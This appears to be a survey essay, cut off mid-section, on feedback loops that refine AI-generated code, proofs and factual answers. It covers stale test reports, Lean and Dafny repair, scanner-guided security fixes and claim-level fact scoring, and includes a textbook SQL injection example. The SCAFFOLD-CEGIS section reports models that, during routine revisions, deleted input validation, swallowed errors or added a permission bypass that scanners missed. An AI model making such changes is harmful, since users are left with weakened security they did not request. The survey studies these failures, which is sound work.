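One of the programs encrypts text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet. An earlier version shifted by twelve. When the 7B model received that version's failure report, it changed the shift back to twelve in all five attempts. Every input and expected output in the report was accurate, but the report described a different program.

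When the 14B model received neutral text with no information in it as a control, half as many programs broke, so part of the damage comes from prompting a model to revise at all. The larger model was more easily misled, but the difference between the two models wasn't statistically reliable.

Running the tests again after each edit prevents the problem. Gao and colleagues also propose attaching a fingerprint of the code to each report, so the loop can discard any report whose fingerprint doesn't match the current program. They tested a version that also kept the last good program and accepted a change only if it passed further tests. The 7B model broke 13 of 135 correct programs without these protections and none with them. It repaired 100 wrong programs without them and 93 with them, so the protections may prevent some repairs.

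Their attempt to repeat this on real software was less informative because it produced so few correct programs for the safeguard to protect. They gave four open-weight models 24 historical bugs from nine Python projects, with a limit of 15 actions per attempt. In 1,152 attempts, the system accepted only 27 fixes, and for three of the four models more than 95% of attempts ran out of actions. Frontier coding agents are much stronger than these models, and it is still unknown how often old reports mislead them on large projects.

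### Repairing proofs

Proofs should suit revision particularly well. Every step of a long proof must be right, so the chance of producing one from scratch can be tiny, but a nearly complete proof may need only one new step.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects 189 programming problems in Lean. In the hardest of its three basic tasks, a model receives a program and its specification and must prove that the program satisfies the specification. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the problems but proved only 4.9% correct in one attempt. Goedel Prover V2, a model trained to write proofs, proved 11.2%.

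They then let six models revise a failed proof up to 64 times, each time with the previous attempt and Lean's error message. The success rate rose to as much as 20.1%. These models are from 2025, and their scores say little about what current models can prove. The comparison with fresh attempts is more useful: revision did better than the same number of independent proofs, both for general models and for the specialised provers. (Equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal cost, since a prompt containing an old proof and its errors is longer.)

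A more precise experiment repaired single steps during the search for a proof. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, built a system that generates several candidate steps at each point and has Lean try them all. A rejected step goes to a second model, along with the error message and the current goal. If the goal is *n* + 0 = *n*, for example, and the first model tries to swap the two terms, the second might instead apply the rule that adding zero changes nothing. The table gives the share of 1,990 theorems solved, with the average time per theorem:

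| Candidates at each point | No repair | One repair per step | Three repairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% (30 s) | 9.0% (30 s) | 9.4% (33 s) |
| 3 | 20.9% (55 s) | 23.8% (84 s) | 24.3% (97 s) |
| 5 | 29.9% (116 s) | 33.5% (192 s) | 34.0% (237 s) |
| 8 | 34.8% (201 s) | 38.7% (367 s) | 38.8% (486 s) |

The first repair supplied 84 to 96% of the total gain, so there is little reason to repair the same step repeatedly. On a second set of problems, with a weaker generator, two repairs per step raised the number of theorems solved from 21 to 42 out of 98, and the system still solved all of the original 21.

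The table leaves some doubt about whether repair was the best use of the extra time. Five candidates with one repair took 192 seconds on average and solved 33.5% of the theorems, while eight candidates without repair took 201 seconds and solved 34.8%. Deng and colleagues caution against comparing average times, because theorems that reach the ten-minute limit inflate them. When they gave each theorem the same time limit, adding a repair to a search with eight candidates gained 2.8 percentage points at ten minutes, and repair did worse only at limits of around 50 seconds. However, because that comparison keeps the number of candidates fixed, it doesn't establish that repair would beat a search with more candidates.

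The second model had advantages besides the error message. It has 4 billion parameters, far more than the generator, and had already learned proof repair. It learned this from a dataset of 260,000 failed proofs paired with error messages and corrections, introduced in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026). Isolating the effect of the message would require a test in which the same model proposes new steps without seeing the failure.

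Even with this training, a single repair attempt turned only 6.2% of rejected steps into valid ones. The rate was 14.6% for steps that had made no progress, 5.4% for unknown names, and 1.8% for type mismatches, where an expression is of the wrong kind for its place. McAndrews's models, by contrast, often fixed unknown names in Python. The two experiments use different models and measure different things, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that the right name in a short Python program is often a few lines away or in the standard library, whereas an unknown name in Lean is often an incorrect version of a theorem's name from a huge library, and the error message doesn't contain the correct one.

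### Dafny and the value of a head start

In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models to write verified Dafny programs for 11 problems from a programming-contest site. GPT-OSS-120B wrote verified programs for none of the problems when given only a description, and for 81.8% when given feedback from Dafny's verifier and a method signature, the line that fixes a program's name, inputs and outputs.

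Most of that increase came from the signature. With the signature and no feedback, GPT-OSS-120B already solved seven of the 11 problems, and feedback raised this to nine. With feedback and no signature it solved none. Across all seven models, feedback barely changed the total:

| Model, with the signature supplied | Solved in five fresh attempts | Solved with up to ten repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7 | 9 |
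| Gemma 4-31B | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 5 | 6 |
| Codestral-22B | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.6-35B | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 8 | 5 |
| Total of 77 | 46 | 48 |

Each figure is the best of five temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output), which inflates the results in both columns. The repair loop also had more chances. However, Gemma 4-31B without a signature solved six problems without feedback and ten with it, the best result for feedback in the experiment. With only 11 problems, differences of one or two mean very little. In one of the conditions without feedback, Gemma solved five problems when allowed three attempts but only three problems when allowed five attempts, which can only be chance variation between runs.

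Erfan and colleagues also describe how repair gets stuck. Models first made syntax errors in Dafny, sometimes indenting code as in Python instead of using braces. Once a program was well formed, it often still lacked an adequate loop invariant, and Qwen 3 Coder tended to submit the same inadequate one repeatedly. Dafny can report that an invariant is too weak but cannot suggest a stronger one.

Hints can help fill that gap. *DafnyPro* (2026) gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet programs with specifications and asked for the missing annotations. Adding hints to a loop that otherwise relied on verifier errors increased the share of verified programs by 10 to 11 percentage points on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that in long repair loops, each round added more helper assertions, making solutions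 much longer than human-written ones.

### Feedback or another try?

McAndrews compared a single attempt with a loop that allowed up to four, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The MBPP results hint at this, because no set-up averaged more than 71.9%, yet each of the 427 problems was solved by at least one set-up in at least one run. Sampling each model repeatedly and keeping any program that passed would surely have raised the scores too.

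This objection has a history. According to İşcan, Olausson, Inala and colleagues found in 2024 that independent samples gained more than self-repair once they counted the cost of the feedback. İşcan's own experiment, in which feedback only tied with fresh attempts, had five conditions in all, which separate the parts of the feedback. In each of the 290 cases, a small model had already failed the task eight times, and each condition allowed it four more attempts:

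| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and facts from the tests | 26 |
| Facts from the tests only | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic filler | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

These models did much worse when shown the failed program, perhaps because they tended to copy it. Facts from the tests then offset this loss, so the feedback looks valuable compared with the filler but no better than starting fresh.

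Feedback with the program and the facts tied with fresh attempts at 26 successes, but more of its successes came early. It had 17 in the first two attempts, compared with eight for fresh attempts, so a loop limited to two attempts would have favoured feedback. Fresh attempts also produced more false successes. Of the 42 cases that passed the visible tests with fresh attempts, 26 also passed the hidden tests, compared with 26 of 35 with feedback.

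In a less encouraging follow-up, *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tried to help a 1.5-billion-parameter model with error patterns learned from earlier failures. On 40 hard cases, the model passed the visible tests 10 times with prompts containing these patterns and 12 times with placebo prompts. Training small add-on weights on the error patterns gave eight passes, the same as no training, while training them on scrambled errors gave 10. The numbers are too small to prove that the content of the patterns is useless, but there is no sign that it helped.

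Larger models can make better use of feedback, but they also need it less on easy tasks. Gao and colleagues' 14B model repaired 120 of 135 wrong programs with detailed test results, and 126 when told that no results were available. It could find most of these bugs by rereading the code. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 harder tasks. A loop with error output from the tests raised the number solved from 11 to 14, and a loop with only a model's critique raised it from 10 to 13. Adding output from a linter, a simple kind of static analyser, did not improve on critique alone. One run per condition is too few to distinguish these scores, but the loop with test output used fewer than half as many tokens.

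The best evidence that feedback beats resampling in ordinary code is still the experiment by Yen and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved when given only a verdict. Together with the results on small models, this suggests that feedback helps when the model can diagnose its own program and the task is hard enough that another attempt would probably fail too. For small models on short problems, resampling is the safer default.

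### Tests that the model writes itself

Many tasks come without tests. The model can write its own, but it may make the same mistake in the tests as in the program. For example, a model that treats the median of an even number of values as the upper of the middle two will write the faulty function above and a test asserting that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 3, so the program will pass. If the model writes a correct program alongside that test, the program will fail, and the reviser may break it.

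A second model can write the tests instead, but its mistakes may not be independent of the first model's. Gao and colleagues found the same problem when they had several models judge programs rather than write tests. Two Qwen models tended to accept the same wrong programs (a correlation of 0.64 when each accepted 70% of all programs). The correlation was close to zero between the larger Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, but at that acceptance rate 24% of the programs the DeepSeek model accepted were wrong, compared with 4% for the Qwen model.

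Chen and colleagues describe CoSPlay, an approach that assumes both programs and tests may be wrong. It keeps a collection of each and uses them to debug one another. This can expose an isolated error in either. A misunderstanding shared by most of the programs and tests would be much harder to catch, because the two would agree.

The alternative is to test general properties, which the model may be able to state without knowing any exact answer. For example, changing the sign of every value should change the sign of the median. The faulty function returns 3 for 1, 2, 3 and 4 but −2 for −1, −2, −3 and −4, so it fails this test without anyone having to work out that the correct median is 2.5. A program can check such a property on thousands of random inputs.

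Properties that are true and easy to state may be too weak to catch an error. For example, reordering the values shouldn't change the median, and adding 10 to each should raise it by 10, but the faulty function passes both tests.

Stating all the properties that matter is harder still. In tests by Ye and colleagues, o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks, but a specification that was neither too strict nor too loose for only 52.3%. One of their examples removes an item from a list. The specification has to require that the list gets shorter by one, that the items before the removed one stay the same, and that the items after it move up. Without the last condition, removing the 3 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could return 1, 2, 4, 4. One true property that the program violates is enough to expose a bug, but a loop that stops when the program satisfies the model's own properties relies on them being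 complete. Ye and colleagues found that models wrote better code when given a correct specification, and that replacing it with one written by a model generally made the results worse.

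## Known vulnerability patterns as feedback

A program with a security flaw usually compiles and passes its tests, because ordinary tests use the inputs that honest users would send. Even the strongest models often write such programs. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies with new experiments, Kadam (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on SusVibes, a set of tasks from real software projects. The model's code passed the functional tests on 94.6% of the tasks but the security tests on only 56.5%. A static analyser can find some of these flaws without anyone writing an attack.

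### From a weakness class to a rule

Most analysers label their findings with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each class of weakness a number. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. (SQL is the language in which programs query databases.) This Python function has the flaw:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
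    return db.execute(query)
```

If a visitor enters `Ada`, the query ends in `name = 'Ada'`, as intended. If the visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, it ends in `name = '' OR '1'='1'`. That condition is true for every row, so the function returns every user in the table.

The standard repair is a parameterised query:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
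```

The database now receives the command and the value separately, and treats whatever the visitor types as a name.

Analysers detect the first version in two main ways. A simple rule matches the shape of the code, here a string that starts with an SQL command and is joined to a variable. A data-flow rule tracks values from the places where outside input enters the program to the places where it can do damage, such as `execute`, and reports any path that lacks a known safeguard. Bandit, a scanner for Python, relies mostly on simple rules, while CodeQL is best known for data-flow rules. Both kinds of report name the weakness class and the line, which makes them about as easy to act on as a compiler's report of an undefined name.

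### A repeatable verdict that is not exact for "secure"

An analyser returns the same findings every time it runs on the same code with the same rules and settings. A refinement loop can turn those findings into a yes or no by accepting any program that has none. This is an exact check of whether the code matches a rule, but most users want to know whether the code is secure, and as a test of security it accepts some vulnerable programs and rejects some secure ones.

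An analyser could still miss a flaw in the repaired `find_user`. If people should see only their own records, a function that returns anyone's record to anyone who asks is seriously flawed, but nothing in its code looks wrong. To detect the flaw, an analyser would need information about who is allowed to see which records. False alarms arise because a rule can't account for the code's purpose. For example, a rule against weak random number generators (CWE-338) may flag a dice game, where the numbers don't need to be unpredictable to an attacker.

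Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, even for a single tool. The Insecure Code Detector is a rule-based scanner in CyberSecEval, a benchmark for insecure code. According to Kadam, its developers checked samples by hand and found that 96% of its flags were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure code. In a later re-run, the scanner flagged only 562 (29%) of 1,916 samples that the benchmark lists as vulnerable.

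The rate can be lower still on programs that work. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on the SecEvalPlus benchmark. For these programs, *d* is therefore at most 0.056, and a reviser that repaired every flagged program would still leave more than 94% of them insecure. False alarms also did damage, because when an alert contradicted the task, the models tended to follow the alert and break the program. This could happen if a task requires a shell command and a rule forbids shell commands.

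### Three rounds with the Insecure Code Detector

Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, used this detector in a loop on 1,404 tasks in eight programming languages. Reflexion is a form of prompting in which the model sees a record of its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. In each round, the model received the task, its previous programs, the weakness classes the detector had found and short hints, with an instruction to remove the flaws and preserve the program's function. These are the shares of programs that counted as secure:

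| Model | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 72.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 84.5% |
| Codestral 22B | 71.9% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 71.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 69.6% | 75.1% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| Average | 70.74% | 76.74% | 78.40% | 79.43% |

The first round accounted for 6.00 of the 8.69 points gained. The net improvement, as a share of the programs still counted as insecure at the start of each round, was 21% in the first round, 7% in the second and 5% in the third. The easy repairs came first, and more feedback of the same kind did not fix most of the remaining programs.

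Datta and colleagues also counted repairs and regressions for each model. In its first round, the Qwen model repaired nearly 8% of all programs, or about three in ten of those that had failed, and introduced flaws into fewer than 1%. By the third round, regressions across the models had risen to around 1 to 2% of programs. Stopping as soon as a program passed would have prevented these regressions, as it did for McAndrews's models. The study similarly recommends one round for every program, then further rounds only for those still flagged.

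The breakdowns by language and weakness class cover only the first drafts, so they don't show which flaws the feedback helped remove. In Python, 78 to 88% of first drafts counted as secure, depending on the model, compared with 59 to 67% in C and 55 to 59% in C#. The models usually avoided hard-coded passwords (83 to 93% secure) and code injection (84 to 98%), but did less well on SQL injection (62 to 74%). Among the common classes, they did worst on weak random number generators (47 to 55%). Datta and colleagues suggest that models do best where a short, standard fix exists. But stricter rules for a language or weakness would also lower its score, even if the code were equally secure.

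An answer in plain English contains no insecure code for the detector to find, so it would pass by default. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the outputs and counted everything except complete code as insecure. Better formatting can therefore look like better security. The revision prompt told the model to return only code, whereas the first prompt was just the benchmark's task, so formatting may explain part of the first-round gain.

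Datta and colleagues ran no functional tests, so a revision that removed the database lookup would have counted as fixing the SQL injection.

### One detector as adviser and judge

In the Reflexion study, the same detector produced the feedback and scored the result. Kadam objects to using one tool for both, because a higher score may show only that the output fits that tool better. The review cites a re-evaluation which found that static analysers had overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37 to 60% of the outputs labelled secure didn't work. However, 94 of 124 studies of loops with tool feedback measured whether the code still worked.

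Kadam then tested an analyser loop against fresh sampling with the same budget of four model calls. The loop returned up to three findings per round from Bandit and two other tools, and kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and reduced the number of findings. The rival procedure, best of four, generated four separate programs, discarded those that failed the visible tests, and chose the one with the least serious findings. The first column below comes from a scanner that also takes in Bandit's reports. The other two come from benchmarks whose tests check that a program both works and withstands attacks:

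| Method | Flagged by the scanner | Working and secure, CWEval | Working and secure, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 42.7% | 74.9% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best of four | 31.2% | 78.2% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, analyser loop | 13.8% | 79.9% | 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, one attempt | 44.9% | 45.0% | 26.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, best of four | 37.8% | 48.1% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, analyser loop | 16.1% | 53.1% | 30.5% |

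The loop removed about two thirds of the flagged programs but produced about the same share of working and secure programs as best of four. The differences on CWEval and BaxBench were within the 95% margin of error for all four models in the main experiment. So using the scanner to choose among fresh programs worked about as well as using it to write feedback.

The loop may still have a small advantage. In Kadam's tests on CWEval, it beat best of four on 11 of 13 models, and its average lead across all 13 was three points. The models all faced the same 119 tasks, so this is weaker evidence than 13 separate experiments. On BaxBench, the loop was behind on three of the four models tested.

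Kadam found the same split between scanner results and tests in a broader comparison of 29 published techniques for secure code, all run on Gemma 4 31B. Compared with best-of-n sampling, 23 of the techniques produced fewer hits from CyberSecEval's detector, which Datta and colleagues also used, but only six raised the share of CWEval programs that were both working and secure. These counts ignore margins of error, so some of the differences will be due to chance.

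### Ten rounds of ordinary requests

People usually ask a model to revise code for reasons other than security. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) studied how repeated revision affects security. They started from 24 small Python and Java programs that handled data such as passwords, file paths and database queries. Each model revised each program in four separate chains of ten revisions, for a total of 96 chains per model. Each chain used one kind of request: add features, improve speed, strengthen security, or follow a vaguely worded instruction.

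With GPT-4o, the scanner Semgrep found more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start in 42 of the 96 chains (43.7%). The rate was 52.8% when the requests were for new features and still 28.6% when they were for better security. These figures include flaws of every severity. Chen and colleagues counted only high and critical flaws in other models' output, and found an increase in 10.5% of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3.

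An obvious protection is to run the scanner after every round and reject any change that adds a finding. The researchers tried this and several alternatives with GPT-5-Nano. To look for flaws that the scanner would miss, they had Claude Opus 4.5 review each program before and after the ten rounds:

| Protection | Chains with more serious scanner findings | Chains with more hidden flaws, according to the reviewer |
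|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner gate | 0% | 20.8% |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner and test gates | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner gate worked as designed by the scanner's own measure, but hidden degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and attempts larger changes. But in their data, the total number of lines changed was almost the same with the gate (71,348) as without protection (71,998), which gives this explanation little support.

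Chance may be a better explanation. The study doesn't give the number of chains behind the hidden-flaw rates. The scanner rates in the same comparison are consistent with 96 chains. The hidden-flaw rates are too, but all of them, including two from other methods, also correspond to whole numbers of chains out of 48, which would be an odd coincidence if the reviewer had covered all 96. If the number is 48, the rates of 12.5%, 20.8% and 2.1% correspond to 6, 10 and 1 chains. Chance could easily produce a rise from 6 to 10 out of 48, or from 12 to 20 out of 96. Adding the test gate also brought the rate back to 12.5%. The experiment therefore shows that a scanner gate can leave hidden degradation in place, but gives only weak evidence that the gate makes it worse.

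The reviewer is another source of uncertainty because a model's count of missing safeguards can vary from one reading to the next, and one extra flaw in the final version is enough to mark a chain as degraded. Comparing two reviews of the same program cancels some of the reviewer's consistent biases but not its random errors. The researchers confirmed three illustrative cases by hand, and say the rates indicate a trend rather than an exact count.

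### How a deleted check escapes the rules

One of those cases began with a request to simplify some database code. The model removed a function called `validate_user_input`. In terms of the earlier example, the change would look like this:

```python
# Before
def find_user(db, name):
    validate_user_input(name)
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))

# After
def find_user(db, name):
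    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Semgrep and CodeQL reported nothing new after the input-checking function was deleted. Their rules match dangerous code that is present, and the remaining query is written in a standard way that resists SQL injection. Neither tool has a record that the program used to check its input, or why. How much the deletion matters depends on what the function checked. It might also have rejected names that cause problems elsewhere in the program.

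In another case, the model was asked for better performance and replaced specific error handling with a block that silently ignores every error. In the third, it was asked for an administrator shortcut and added a way to bypass the permission checks.

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS addresses this by recording the safeguards before each revision and treating them as constraints, which Chen and colleagues call anchors. It finds them in several ways:

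- It searches for telling names, such as functions that start with `validate_` or `sanitize_`.
- It traces back from dangerous operations, such as running a database query, to find functions that can stop bad input on the way. This catches safeguards with unusual names, such as `isSafePath`.
- It looks for protective code patterns, such as parameterised queries and errors raised when a user lacks permission.
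- It adds general requirements for the type of task, for example that every SQL query must be parameterised.

The system then accepts a revision only if the tests pass, the scanner finds no new serious flaws, the change stays within a size limit, and the important anchors remain. If a revision fails a check, the model receives a report on the violated constraint and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, the system restores the previous version. The system also turns repeated failures into written advice for later rounds, such as a warning against deleting validation functions.

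The name refers to counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, but the counterexamples here are plain-language failure reports, so the method does not prove security. It guarantees only that an accepted change adds no serious scanner findings and removes no protected anchor.

With all these parts, the reviewer found more hidden flaws in 2.1% of the chains, probably one of 48. The drop from ten chains under the scanner gate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop from six chains with no protection is less certain. The system completed only 77% of the requested changes, which may explain some of the improvement, since a change that isn't made can't remove a safeguard. The programs still changed a great deal, however. Chen and colleagues tested versions with individual parts switched off but published only scanner-based security rates for them, so the anchors' contribution to the 2.1% result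 is unknown.

### Cleaner scans and worse code

More scanner feedback can also reduce the quality of code even as the number of findings falls. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes a training set of about 10,000 Python tasks, each with an insecure and a supposedly secure solution by GPT-4o. CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4% of the secure solutions. That share fell to 12.7% after GPT-4o revised them once using the reports, and to 9.4% after three rounds.

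The extra rounds also produced overengineered code, with additional complexity for the sake of security. To measure the effect, the researchers trained StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on each version of the data. They scored security with the same two analysers, and function with the tests of a separate coding benchmark:

| Training data | Data with findings | Trained model's insecure programs | Trained model's correct programs |
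|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Three rounds | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

One round improved both security and correctness. Two more rounds cut the share of flagged data by another 3.3 points, but the resulting model wrote insecure programs slightly more often and correct ones less often. The security difference is too small to mean much by itself. The drop in correctness is more worrying because it reversed most of the gain from the first round. Discarding every solution that still had a finding after one round made no clear difference to security (11.7%) and slightly reduced correctness (37.9%).

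### Scoring security and function together

A useful security score has to require working code, because a program that does nothing can be safe. Many earlier evaluations tested security on one set of programs and functionality on another, which can hide a technique that makes code safer by breaking it. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025) tested both on the same programs, using three static analysers and two language models to look for security flaws. It found that four leading techniques often improved security by sacrificing functionality, and many even did worse than the model they were meant to improve.

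Scanner feedback can improve code security even when the scanner isn't used to measure it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* compared ways of using scanner alerts, and measured security with each benchmark's own checks. In one method, called Steering, an alert interrupts the model while it is writing. The system goes back to an earlier point, adds the alert to the user's message and lets the model continue. With a recent DeepSeek model on the RiskyPy benchmark, Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The best conventional revision loop reached 66.2% but used more than five times as many tokens.

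These gains are much larger than the loop's advantage over best of four in Kadam's experiment. This may be partly because they are measured against a single attempt, which a loop with several model calls should be expected to beat. The benchmarks also differ in how many of their flaws an analyser can detect, as the 5.6% on SecEvalPlus shows. Model strength also matters, as two Qwen2.5 models often failed when a fix required restructuring the program. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* recommends using alerts with a capable model, for rules that have a local fix, and after removing alerts that conflict with the task.

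Tests that carry out an attack can replace the scanner altogether. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, built the same course-management website in Python, JavaScript and PHP. The three versions passed all 37 of their functional tests but failed 26 security tests, such as attempts to read another course's data. For each failed test, a model received the test and some of the code, diagnosed the flaw and wrote a patch. Cheng then ran the security test again together with every functional test for that version:

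| Model and language | Secure and correct after one attempt | After up to two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5, Python | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| GLM-5, Python | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| ChatGPT-5, JavaScript | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| GLM-5, JavaScript | 3 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| ChatGPT-5, PHP | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| GLM-5, PHP | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Total | 16 of 52 | 37 of 52 |

After up to two repair attempts, 40 of the 52 security tests passed, but three of those repairs each broke a functional test. A score based on security alone would have counted them as successes.

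For its second attempt, the model received the result of the first and, where needed, files missing from the original prompt. The improvement therefore combines the effects of feedback, extra context and another attempt, and Cheng has no control that separates them. The test that scored each repair had also appeared in the prompt, so the objection to using the same tool for feedback and scoring applies here too. Blocking a working attack is still stronger evidence of a repair than avoiding a suspicious pattern, but someone has to write an attack for every flaw they want to catch, whereas a scanner comes with its rules.

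Functional tests can also stop an analyser loop from accepting revisions that break a program. Kadam describes an experiment by Blyth and colleagues in which GPT-4o revised code using Bandit and another analyser, and the system rejected any revision that failed the tests. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that worked rose by about ten percentage points. This check prevents only the failures that the tests can detect. In Kadam's own runs, the analyser loop lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the hidden tests of an old coding benchmark from 96.4% to 90.2%, although every accepted revision had passed the visible tests. The loop made no clear difference on programming contests held after the model's training data ended, but it lowered the score from 75.2% to 66.2% on DeepSWE, a newer set of tasks in whole software projects.

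### What a clean scan supports

After a scanner loop, the safest claim is that the analyser no longer finds the listed patterns in this code. This can be valuable for a well-understood flaw with a standard fix. For example, a team that wants no SQL queries built by joining strings can have the loop replace them, use tests to confirm that the searches still work, and reject any later change that brings the pattern back.

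Claiming that a certain percentage of programs is secure requires much more. The detector's reported error rates in Datta and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of the difference. It flagged 29.3% of the first drafts, including outputs that counted as insecure for other reasons. If 96% of those flags were right and the detector caught 79% of the insecure programs, another 7.5% of programs had flaws that it missed, so the loop had no feedback about them. If those flaws remained after three rounds, about 73% of the programs were secure, compared with the reported 79%. With the 29% detection rate from the later re-run, the true figure would be far lower.

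## How factual accuracy is turned into a signal

A factual checker has to split an answer into separate claims before judging it, because most answers are partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. It therefore scores atomic claims, which each contain one piece of information, instead of sentences, and most later methods do the same.

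### From a biography to ten verdicts

A model first splits the answer into atomic claims. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "he joined King Oliver's band" becomes "Louis Armstrong joined King Oliver's band". A search for the original wording would find nothing useful.

The system then drops any sentence that evidence can't confirm or refute, such as opinion, advice or fiction. For example, it would drop a sentence in the biography that calls Armstrong the greatest musician of his century.

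The next step is to retrieve evidence. Some systems look everything up in one fixed source, while others send each claim to a search engine. *LLMpedia*, a 2026 project in which language models wrote an encyclopedia from memory, searches only for the article's subject, so the wording of a false claim can't influence which pages come back. *EAVer*, another 2026 system, groups related claims and reuses evidence, since ten claims about one person would otherwise lead to ten similar searches.

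A judge, usually another language model, then compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or not found. The last two labels are easy to confuse. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) give their judge the example of a claim that a school was founded in 1920. The judge should label the claim contradicted if the evidence gives the founding year as 1850, and not found if the evidence mentions only the school's location.

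Suppose the biography of Armstrong yields ten claims, and the evidence is a current encyclopedia article:

| Claim about Louis Armstrong | Verdict |
|---|---|
| He was born in New Orleans | Supported |
| He was born in 1900 | Contradicted |
| He played the trumpet | Supported |
| He joined King Oliver's band in Chicago in 1922 | Supported |
| He made records with a group called the Hot Five | Supported |
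| His "Hello, Dolly!" reached number one in America in 1964 | Supported |
| He recorded "What a Wonderful World" | Supported |
| He died in New York in 1971 | Supported |
| His first cornet cost five dollars | Not found |
| He carried a lucky coin on every tour | Not found |

The five-dollar cornet comes from Armstrong's own account of his childhood, and the lucky coin is made up. Both receive the same verdict because the article mentions neither.

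The last step is to combine the verdicts into a score or a decision.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore, one of three methods that established this procedure, measured the share of claims in biographies that Wikipedia supported. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, whose overall scores came within two percentage points of the human ones.

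SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could cover topics other than biographies. It also added a step that rewrites vague claims and another that removes irrelevant ones. Its score reflects both how much information an answer contains and how accurate that information is.

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, whereas FActScore and SAFE extract every claim, including statements such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore also gives the model the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need SAFE's rewriting step. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

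VeriScore started with three verdicts but reduced them to two. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 176 supported (55%), only nine contradicted (2.8%) and the rest inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song, Kim and Iyyer merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. This makes sense for a score, but a reviser can no longer tell which claims were contradicted, and the evidence against those claims often includes the right answer.

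### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let *T* be the number of claims in an answer and *S* the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is

*P* = *S* / *T*

and equals 70% for the Armstrong biography. Papers define precision in different ways, however. Saeed and Razniewski leave out the claims they can't verify, which would give seven out of eight, or 87.5%.

Precision alone rewards short answers, since a biography with a single true claim scores 100%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a measure of recall,

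*R* = min(1, *S* / *K*)

where *K* is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

or zero if no claim has support. When *S* is no greater than *K*, this simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*). An unsupported claim therefore lowers the score by making *T* larger.

The score depends heavily on *K*. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 in SAFE's original tests with *K* = 64 but 66.4 with *K* = 178. VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, so adding a model to the comparison can change the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Recall in this sense also measures only quantity, so true but irrelevant claims can raise it even if the answer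 omits the facts that matter.

### A yes or no that is still not exact

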